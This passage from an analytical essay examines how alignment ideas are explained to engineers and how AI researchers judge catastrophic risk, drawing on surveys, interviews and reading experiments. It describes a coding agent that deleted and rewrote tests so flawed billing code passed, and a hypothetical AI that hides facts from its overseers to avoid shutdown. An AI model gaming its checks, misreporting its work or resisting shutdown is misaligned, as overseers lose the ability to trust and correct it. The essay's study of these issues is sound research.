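A security analyst would instead write that the agent had permission to alter the files the team used to judge its work. Security teams have long-standing rules against this. "Least privilege" means giving each user only the access the job requires, and "separation of duties" means that nobody approves their own work. Sancho (2026) takes this approach to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, and urges security teams to concentrate on what agents can reach and what they may do there.

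Locking the test folder stops the agent from deleting, rewriting or disabling tests, whether bad training, a careless instruction or an outside attacker caused the behaviour. But the agent still needs permission to write the billing code, and it can cheat within that permission by writing code that recognises three test dates. Security language also encourages people to look for an opponent, when the pressure to cheat came from a reward the agent's own developer chose.

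An alignment researcher would say that training rewarded passing tests while the company wanted correct invoices, and that the agent learned to pursue the reward. Unlike the bug report and the security finding, this explanation implies that the agent will probably cut corners on other tasks where the check is easier to satisfy than the real goal. It also suggests a remedy in training, such as scoring the agent on tests it can't see or edit.

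The billing team, however, can't retrain a model it rents, so it can't act on the diagnosis alone this week. The word "misaligned" is also too broad. It applies both to deleting three tests and to resisting shutdown, and a manager may think an engineer means the second when the engineer means the first. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly objects to "rogue" as a humanising word that makes good headlines but hides the important issues.

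Unlike the bug report and the security finding, the alignment description raises the difficulty of defining aligned behaviour. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) separates defining aligned behaviour from enforcing it, and calls both difficult. The bug report and the security finding are written as if the 40 tests fully described what the company wants. If no test covers refunds, an agent could pass all 40 honestly and still overcharge customers.

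The team can restore the tests today, lock the folder this week, and report the behaviour to the model's developer, since only the developer can change the training.

### Are the words really the obstacle?

Field's survey suggests that experts can hold ideas from alignment research even when they don't know the terms for them. 51% of respondents agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the term for this idea. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% agreed without really knowing the term.

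The averages show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.71 on this statement and academics 3.35, although most of the academics hardly knew the term. Only about seven safety researchers answered, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The groups were much further apart on a statement with no jargon, "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", where academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.

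People can agree with the statement about drives without understanding the thesis. "Spontaneously emerge" suggests something like an animal's survival instinct, which might or might not appear in a machine, but instrumental convergence requires only a goal that shutdown would interrupt. Someone who expects an instinct might test a model by asking whether it fears being replaced, whereas a person who has followed the argument would give it a long task, arrange for a shutdown halfway through, and see what it does.

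Knowing alignment vocabulary matters more for finding the research than for believing it. An engineer who suspects that her agent is gaming its tests can see that deleting tests is a bad sign without knowing the phrase "reward hacking", but she needs the phrase to find out how other people have detected this behavior.

### Rewriting the problems for engineers

Researchers noticed the language problem early, and some tried to fix it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues, restated the field's concerns as five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to care about vases (negative side effects). It might cover a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking), or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might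 be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). Its owner can't check every decision about what to throw away, so the robot has to learn from occasional checks that a stray phone is not rubbish (scalable oversight).

The authors kept superintelligence in the background, arguing that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt, took the same approach after large language models had arrived. It divided the work into making models robust, monitoring them for hazards, aligning them, and reducing dangers in the systems around them, such as weak cybersecurity.

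Both papers had mixed results as attempts to reach outsiders. Roytburg and Miller credit the 2016 paper with turning philosophical worries into a technical research programme, which led to work on control and on interpreting models. But nearly nine years later, most of Field's respondents still hardly knew the term "scalable oversight". Its meaning had also changed. In 2016 it referred to supervising a robot whose work a person could judge but didn't have time to check in full. Researchers now use it mainly for work that a person couldn't judge even with plenty of time.

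More recent attempts borrow the language of professions that already have budgets and procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan present AI control as security for AI agents. They want more research on it, usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt those tools. They argue that extra money will probably do more good in control than in alignment, though they warn that controlling more capable agents will take more than 30-year-old security methods. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026) borrows more from cybersecurity, proposing to define red lines for AI, test them and prove compliance.

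Critics of translating alignment vocabulary for people outside the field usually object that the translation leaves out the long-term problem, and the objection has some force. A compliance test only measures behaviour during the test, so a system that behaved well only because it recognised the test would pass. That possibility is one of the main reasons people worry about superhuman AI, and a company could comply with every red line on its list without finding out whether its system has this problem. Roytburg and Miller report that AI safety researchers often treat alignment as a formal property to verify, using benchmarks in place of judgements about values, and that critics call this "safetywashing".

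The commenter on *PSA* who counted a few hundred alignment researchers partly agreed, writing that machine-learning researchers and policy makers do underrate work on methods that would hold at any level of capability. But the commenter thought it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. Reward hacking supports that view, because the deleted tests and the feared superhuman version of the problem have the same cause. Compliance supports it less well, since a company can finish a checklist and stop.

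A careful translator can mention the long-term problem briefly. The billing team's bug report needs only one more line: "A more capable agent might have cheated in a way our review would miss." Any engineer can understand that, and it gives her a reason to ask how the team would check work that it can't fully review.

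## What AI professionals believe about the risks

More than half of the AI researchers in a survey want to slow or stop the development of frontier models, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). Sandle takes the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

The majority figure comes from one news report and groups respondents who would slow AI development with those who would stop it. A researcher who wants a few more months of testing before each release counts the same as one who would ban new models outright, and either might be thinking of jobs, fraud or extinction. Interpreting the figure requires the exact question, the answer options and the list of people who received the survey.

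Six weeks earlier, Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, had reported a warning from AI pioneers and executives about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Researchers may have grown more worried since the large surveys of 2023 and 2024, or the subject may simply have been on their minds after that warning. Comparing the results can't show which explanation is right, because those surveys asked different questions.

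The older surveys also seem to contradict each other. In one, about 3% of researchers named existential risk (humanity's extinction or permanent loss of control over its future) as their main worry about AI. In the other, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at one in ten or higher.

### An open question about worries

The 3% figure comes from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL). They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a popular preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government.

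Of the AI researchers surveyed, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). In a 2023 survey of the British public that O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, 28% thought the risks were greater. The two groups differed more about benefits than about harms. Both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three harms, but 36% of the public doubted that AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers.

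The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). More people named hype (5.1%) than existential risk (3.4%, or about 126 people).

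The existential-risk category is narrow, however. O'Donovan and colleagues used separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer under "safety" warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was approaching and that no one was ready for it. An alignment researcher would probably share that concern.

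Adding all five categories gives 12%. The true share is somewhat lower if any answers fell into more than one category, but it can't be below 4%, the share in the largest. Even 12% is only about half the share who mentioned bad or careless use by people, which was nearly 25%. This more generous count therefore still supports the paper's main finding that most researchers, when asked for their biggest worry, don't mention the problems alignment research exists to solve.

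About 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who didn't think so) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). But they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so convincing engineers that very powerful AI is coming might make them keener to build it.

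Researchers at companies were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more of them named hype (7% versus 4%) or jobs (9% versus 7%) as their main concern. Similar shares across sectors agreed that most people don't understand the potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

The survey's low response rate leaves room for error. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. Participants were unpaid, and the team acknowledges that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field.

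The answers are also more than two years old. As Tech Brew points out, the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In summer 2024, most respondents would have had little or no experience with coding agents that could work alone for hours or that cheated on their tests.

### Asking for a probability

The much higher figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals. The results are dated, since they reflect what researchers expected less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

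The group asked about extinction in four ways, giving different versions of the question to random subsets of respondents. One version covered only the next hundred years. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. The median answer was 5% on three versions and 10% on the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys.

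Grace and colleagues asked these respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Good outcomes were more likely than bad ones according to 68% of them. But 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

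The two surveys roughly agree on the overall balance of good and bad. So does a third survey, by Luye Bao and two colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues call more robust than the AI Impacts one. Of the 2,352 AI scientists in that survey, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Only 21% were simply positive.

Critics of the AI Impacts survey object to its question about human extinction and to the people who asked it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking for a probability of extinction inherently promotes the idea of such a threat. It also points to the surveyors' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a danger to humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the question treats researchers as forecasters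 and gives them no way to describe the risk in their own terms.

Grace has a good reply to the suspicion, behind some of these objections, that worried people were more likely to take the survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders, and about 15% of the people contacted took part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the extinction questions can't have driven many people away. Half of respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

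AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% chose the highest answer, "a great deal", so committed safety researchers made up at most roughly a tenth of the sample. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", Grace found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was still 5%.

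That result largely rules out activists as the source of the headline figure, but it also weakens the figure. The option "very little" came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", so some of the respondents behind the 5% had barely considered the question. Five per cent is a natural choice for someone who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". People with no practice in estimating probabilities might write the same number when they mean one in ten thousand.

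The survey's results show how far wording can move such answers. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues report this gap openly but can't fully explain it. If a change in wording can move a forecast by 69 years, there is little reason to rely on the difference between 5% and 10%.

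Grace writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and she defends them only as evidence against the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey's thousands of answers show that this claim is false, even if every individual number is a guess.

### How one person can give both answers

The same person could be among the 97% in the UCL survey and the worried 38% to 51% in the AI Impacts survey, because UCL and AI Impacts asked different questions. For example, an image recognition researcher might be fairly sure that criminals already use fake videos to rob people, and also think there is a 10% chance that AI far beyond today's will one day cause human extinction. She would answer "deepfakes" when UCL asked for the one thing that most worried her, and "10%" when AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction.

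An open question like this one measures what comes to mind first and what people rank highest, but not what worries them second most. The result could have been 3.4% even if all 3,718 respondents believed there was a 10% chance of extinction. Asking for a probability has the opposite weakness, because it raises the subject with people who might never have mentioned it and doesn't let them say that something else matters more.

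The two surveys also asked about different things. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about "AI", which most people in 2024 would have taken to mean chatbots, image generators and recommendation systems. Grace and colleagues asked about advanced AI that did not yet exist. Someone who thinks such machines are 60 years away can consider them very dangerous and still not worry about them now.

Two people can give the same estimate of a risk and feel differently about it. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Another researcher could also say 10% and be reassured that extinction is unlikely.

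The two teams disagree partly about what expert surveys are for. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team's own account of its work, says researchers' answers are valuable for their insight into current perceptions of risk rather than as predictions. Grace and colleagues also write that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, but they reply to sceptics that every AI policy already rests on a guess about the future. Whether a government rushes a technology or regulates it slowly, it is guessing how large the harms will be.

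More specific questions can avoid some of these problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated specific harms under different assumptions about AI progress. They expected losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be roughly 52% higher if AI's abilities advance rapidly than if they advance slowly. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Researchers can later check such forecasts against what happened, and an engineer can connect her own work to a rise in cybercrime more easily than to extinction.

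Anyone planning a course for engineers would probably learn more from the UCL answers, because they show what people already care about. Opening the course with misuse would address a much more common concern than opening with extinction, which is the main worry of about one researcher in 30. The AI Impacts figures suggest that many of the same people wouldn't dismiss the risk of extinction when it came up later.

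### Interviews about AI that improves AI

Interviews let people explain their views at greater length than either survey did. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left frontier labs, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

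Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is 80%, far more than 3.4%, but the participants were not a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues found seven of them by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and another eight through relevant conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. They invited 182 people, and those who agreed knew that they would spend most of an hour on this subject.

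Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth, the scenario in which AI research speeds up so much that people can no longer follow or control it. One common argument for this doubt is that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so better AI researchers would bring steadily smaller gains. The only two participants who disliked the term "intelligence explosion" were a postdoctoral fellow and a doctoral student.

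They differed less over whether automating AI research was a serious risk. All but five of the 25 ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks, so at least four of the nine academics and at least six of the 11 current and former lab researchers must have done so. An academic can doubt that progress will explode and still think that automating AI research is dangerous.

Most participants broadly expected AI systems to first speed up programming, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole cycles of research by themselves. A research scientist at a frontier lab expected that a model very good at coding would need only a little more work to become good at machine-learning research too. Beyond that point, predictions diverged, particularly about timing.

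Many of the worries were as much about companies as about AI systems. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. Several pointed out that selling its best research model would help a lab's competitors and take computing power away from its own research. A start-up founder disagreed, arguing that labs have to show investors growing revenue and can't afford to hold a model back.

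The participants most often worried that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public view. In the UCL survey, an answer about power in the hands of a few companies would have gone under "power concentration", which got 3.9%, rather than existential risk. Some of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from how the UCL team sorted the answers, because people who fear what a company might do with self-improving AI don't always describe that as a fear of AI.

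Almost all participants favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they were split on "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A researcher who doubted explosive growth in September 2025 might answer differently today, or might point out that faster research has not yet led to it.

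### Tools and agents

Some of the disagreement about risk may come from different views of what an AI system is. Field also asked the experts in the familiarity survey how much they agreed with nine statements based on objections AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. Their answers formed two clusters.

People with the first set of views see AI as a *controllable tool*. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also tend to want AGI sooner. One respondent wrote that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

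People with the second set of beliefs see AI as an *uncontrollable agent*. They tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field says they are more likely to compare future AI to a new species than to software. When he asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one person answered that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", which matches a belief from the first set almost word for word.

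The table gives each group's average answers on the 1-to-5 agreement scale, with the wording slightly shortened.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
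| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers and industry respondents are furthest apart on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, with a gap of 2 points. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.55 points between groups this small (about seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry), given how widely answers to this statement varied across the survey. The 2-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though neither group is a representative sample.

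Views about AGI might explain part of that gap. Safety researchers tended to think existing methods can produce it, while academics and people in industry tended to disagree. Someone who expects current methods to stall has less reason to fear what they will lead to. If so, some people could become more worried as models improve and a stall looks less likely, even without new arguments about alignment.

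Field calls the clusters "distinct worldviews", which goes further than the data. He linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Links of that strength show that certain beliefs tend to go together, but not that experts divide into two camps. The same pattern would appear if experts were spread along a range between the two views, with most of them somewhere in the middle.

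Across the whole survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. They might think that headlines exaggerate the risks, but that the risks still deserve serious work.

The industry respondents were mixed in the same way. They scored highest on the belief that future AIs will be mere tools, yet on average they leaned slightly towards expecting self-preservation drives and slightly against the idea that people can always use the off switch. About 36% of them, which would be five of the 14, preferred rapid development of AGI, while safety researchers mostly wanted it "eventually, but not soon".

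All three groups disagreed, on average, that safety work slows progress and wastes time, and only 17% of all respondents agreed. People in industry disagreed most strongly, with an average score of 1.86 compared with 2.14 for safety researchers, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

One possible reason is that people use the word "safety" loosely. An engineer who thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown may still want tests that catch an agent deleting files or an assistant leaking customer data. Field didn't ask which kind of safety work respondents had in mind. If they were thinking of everyday failures, their support might not extend to research on systems that resist shutdown. But a method that catches a coding agent cheating on its tests is useful to people on either side of the argument about catastrophe.

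## Whether learning about alignment changes minds

The deficit model, applied to AI, is the idea that engineers doubt the risks because they don't know the research. If that is right, teaching them the research should make them worry more, and the people who know most about alignment should already be the most worried. Among AI researchers, knowing more about alignment is weakly associated with worrying more, but it is much harder to show that the knowledge causes the worry. The few studies that have tried were small or had no control group.

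### Familiarity and worry in Field's survey

Field argues that scepticism about AI safety may come "more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". His main evidence is a correlation of −0.23 between how well respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" and how strongly they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks.

Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. The correlation of −0.23 means that people who knew the term better tended to agree less. Squaring it gives about 5%, the share of the variation in one answer that is associated with the other, so familiarity with the term is a poor guide to any one person's opinion.

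Field calls the link strong in his conclusion, but it falls just short of his own threshold of 0.25 for linking two beliefs. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.40, so the true relationship could be anywhere from near zero to fairly substantial.

Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% (about 4 of 26) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% (about 35 of 85) of the rest. The gap was smaller for instrumental convergence, where 29% of those who knew the concept expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Groups of this size would often differ that much by chance.

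Worry might also lead to knowledge, since a researcher who becomes uneasy about AI may look for papers on the subject and pick up the terms along the way. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports, from AI Impacts data, that researchers who had thought extensively about human-level machines were more sympathetic to alignment research, but their sympathy may have led them to think about such machines in the first place. A shared cause might also produce both worry and knowledge. Someone who expects human-level machines within ten years has reason to worry and to read about alignment.

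Safety researchers alone could explain most of the correlation, because they are both informed and worried. The seven or so who rated the statement about overstated risks gave it an average of 1.57, compared with about 3.2 for everyone else. If all seven knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and familiarity was unrelated to opinion among the other respondents, the whole sample would still show a correlation of roughly −0.14 to −0.19.

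These seven people account for less of the result on switching AIs off. None of them can have agreed, because their average answer was only 1.29. If all seven were among the 26 people who knew scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the share of that group who agreed from 15% to 21%, still well below 41%. But the group would then have only 19 people, so the 20-point gap could be due to chance.

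Field also cites the 77% who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that result fits his argument poorly. Since 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, at least 40% of respondents must have been in that group and still agreed that researchers should be concerned.

The deficit model can also be used against the worried. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with mainstream machine learning, so a sceptic could claim that their alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work. Field instead attributes their lower familiarity to a concern with future superintelligent systems rather than the failures of existing ones. That is reasonable, but a sceptic could give an equally reasonable explanation for not having read the alignment literature.

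### A short reading

Field also ran an experiment, which in principle can separate cause from correlation. Each respondent rated nine statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and then rated the same statements again.

One text was from "Of Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell, author of a leading AI textbook, summarises the alignment problem. Another was from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns mainly about technologies other than AI. An extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" described a vivid near-future scenario. The control group read a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

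After reading, respondents were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say researchers should be concerned, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Readers of Aschenbrenner's scenario responded much like readers of the WIRED article. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The study was too small to support that reading. Only 87 people got past the texts, or about 22 per text. A comparison of two groups of 22 has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. For the statement about overstated risks, that is a full point on the five-point scale. Combining the three warning texts and comparing them with the control lowers the minimum difference to about 0.7 standard deviations.

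Asking each person twice helps because researchers can compare changes instead of final answers. If answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the combined comparison could detect an average shift of about half a step, so a text that moved one reader in three by a single step could easily have gone unnoticed. A simple comparison needs about 175 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a respectable effect for a few minutes of reading.

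Up to 24 people may also have left the survey when they reached the texts. If some sceptics quit because a text irritated them, its remaining readers would look more worried than the full group given that text would have.

Some written comments suggest why more reading might not persuade everyone. When asked what they found implausible, several respondents objected to extrapolating from trends. One wrote that the same logic, applied to computer chips, would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics. This person understood the argument but rejected one of its steps. A clearer explanation of the trend would not have changed their mind, though evidence about whether it was continuing might have.

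### An hour in a lecture hall

An event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a clearer shift in views, though in a general audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

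Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies went largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

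| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as the deficit model predicts. But before the talk, people who had read a great deal about the subject were no more worried than people who had read a little, and afterwards the less informed gave higher estimates than the well informed. None of the ten people at "expert level" became more worried, but that is too few people to show a pattern. "Expert" here means well read on these arguments, not necessarily employed in AI.

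The Kestin and Soares study had no control group, and the speaker helped write it. Attendees answered the same questions twice within a couple of hours, the second time just after hearing which answer the speaker favoured. An anonymous poll reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it. The attendees had also chosen to come, and their average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16% average among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Nobody surveyed them again later, so some of the shift may have faded by the next day.

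The format of Field's texts may have mattered as much as their content. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes experiments in which AI models were most successful at persuading people in long, information-dense conversations. The experiments didn't focus on technical audiences, and AISI doubts how often people would have such conversations outside a study. Still, the results make it risky to conclude from Field's short texts that experts can't be persuaded.

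### Ninety-seven interviews

The best evidence on longer conversations with AI researchers comes from interviews with 97 of them in February and March 2022, which Gates (2022) describes in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of the researchers were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came through recommendations. About two-thirds were academics and about a fifth worked in industry.

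The invitation offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, so it probably attracted fewer people who were already worried than Field's invitation did. But fewer than about 5% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who did were probably unusually willing to talk.

Gates put two arguments to them using an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, its owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. It is already difficult to turn goals like these into something a machine can optimise, so a highly capable system might pursue something other than what its designers meant. In the second, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, and that people approve its plans based on a one-page memo. It could protect its plans by leaving inconvenient facts out of the memo.

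Fifty-five of the 97 called the argument about designers' intentions valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 said the same of the argument about shutdown. Many also raised objections, including some who accepted the arguments at another point.

Some objections came from misunderstandings that a good explanation might clear up. The most common reply to the shutdown argument was that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that made it resist shutdown. This partly misses the point, because instrumental convergence applies to almost any objective. Other people expected humans or other AI systems to supervise the machine closely enough to stop it, which is a prediction about how well scalable oversight will work.

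A researcher can know the whole alignment literature and still have other objections. Several researchers expected developers to solve alignment in the normal course of building AI, or to catch failures in testing before release. Others said that people are badly aligned with each other too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Seventeen thought misuse was the bigger problem.

Researchers who had heard of AI alignment were only modestly more likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions. Roughly six in ten of them accepted it once they heard it, compared with a little over half of those who had never heard of the field. This is some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle. The result is still encouraging for anyone planning a course, because the newcomers who accepted the argument did so within an hour and without needing its vocabulary.

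Expectations about AGI mattered more. Gates concluded that believing AGI will arrive is more or less a prerequisite for worrying about it. These expectations could also shift during an interview. Of 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, 9 also estimated when it might. The project checked 4 of these cases, and in each one the estimate came later in the interview, which suggests a change of mind.

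### Five months later

In late July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

The 51% doesn't show which way beliefs moved, because respondents weren't asked. Only 45% of those who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Some people in that 60% may have accepted the argument later. Others may have found the discussion interesting and ended up with better reasons to disagree.

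These results are all self-reported. People who were paid for a pleasant conversation may say yes out of politeness, and few can reliably tell what changed their opinions over five months. There was also no control group. If Gates had interviewed another 97 researchers about an unrelated topic, such as peer review, some of them would probably also have reported that their beliefs about AI had changed by July, because the technology was moving quickly. Only a comparison between the two groups could show how much the arguments changed people's beliefs.

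Gates asked 58 people at the end of their interviews whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), which suggests that their answers were meaningful. But both answers were self-reported, and Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unpersuaded or frustrated.

Stated interest in alignment didn't predict action. Thirteen researchers had said they might work on alignment, usually if they could learn more or find a suitable problem, but none of them later reported doing anything new. The 12 researchers who did report something new had all either said they wouldn't work on alignment or not answered that question. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to judge a course by how many participants say they are interested at the end.

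### What researchers like to read

Later in 2022, for *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Collin Burns had 28 authors from leading machine-learning conferences rate eight introductory readings and talks on how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them.

Jacob Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay Sam Bowman wrote for fellow language researchers. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra did almost as badly, although both are popular among people already involved in AI safety. Participants preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers. They often complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

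These ratings measure appeal, which may have little to do with persuasion. One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly discusses AI risk before its last post, and that an article on an unrelated subject could have won. Another hoped for material that would persuade researchers and also state the most serious concerns directly, since the best-liked texts might be popular because they leave those concerns out. Field's experiment gives some support to this distinction. His respondents rated Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" the most convincing of the four texts, but he detected no clear change in its readers' beliefs.

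Marius Hobbhahn reached similar conclusions from between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, during his studies in Tübingen. Some were long discussions and others were brief chats beside a poster. He describes them in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022).

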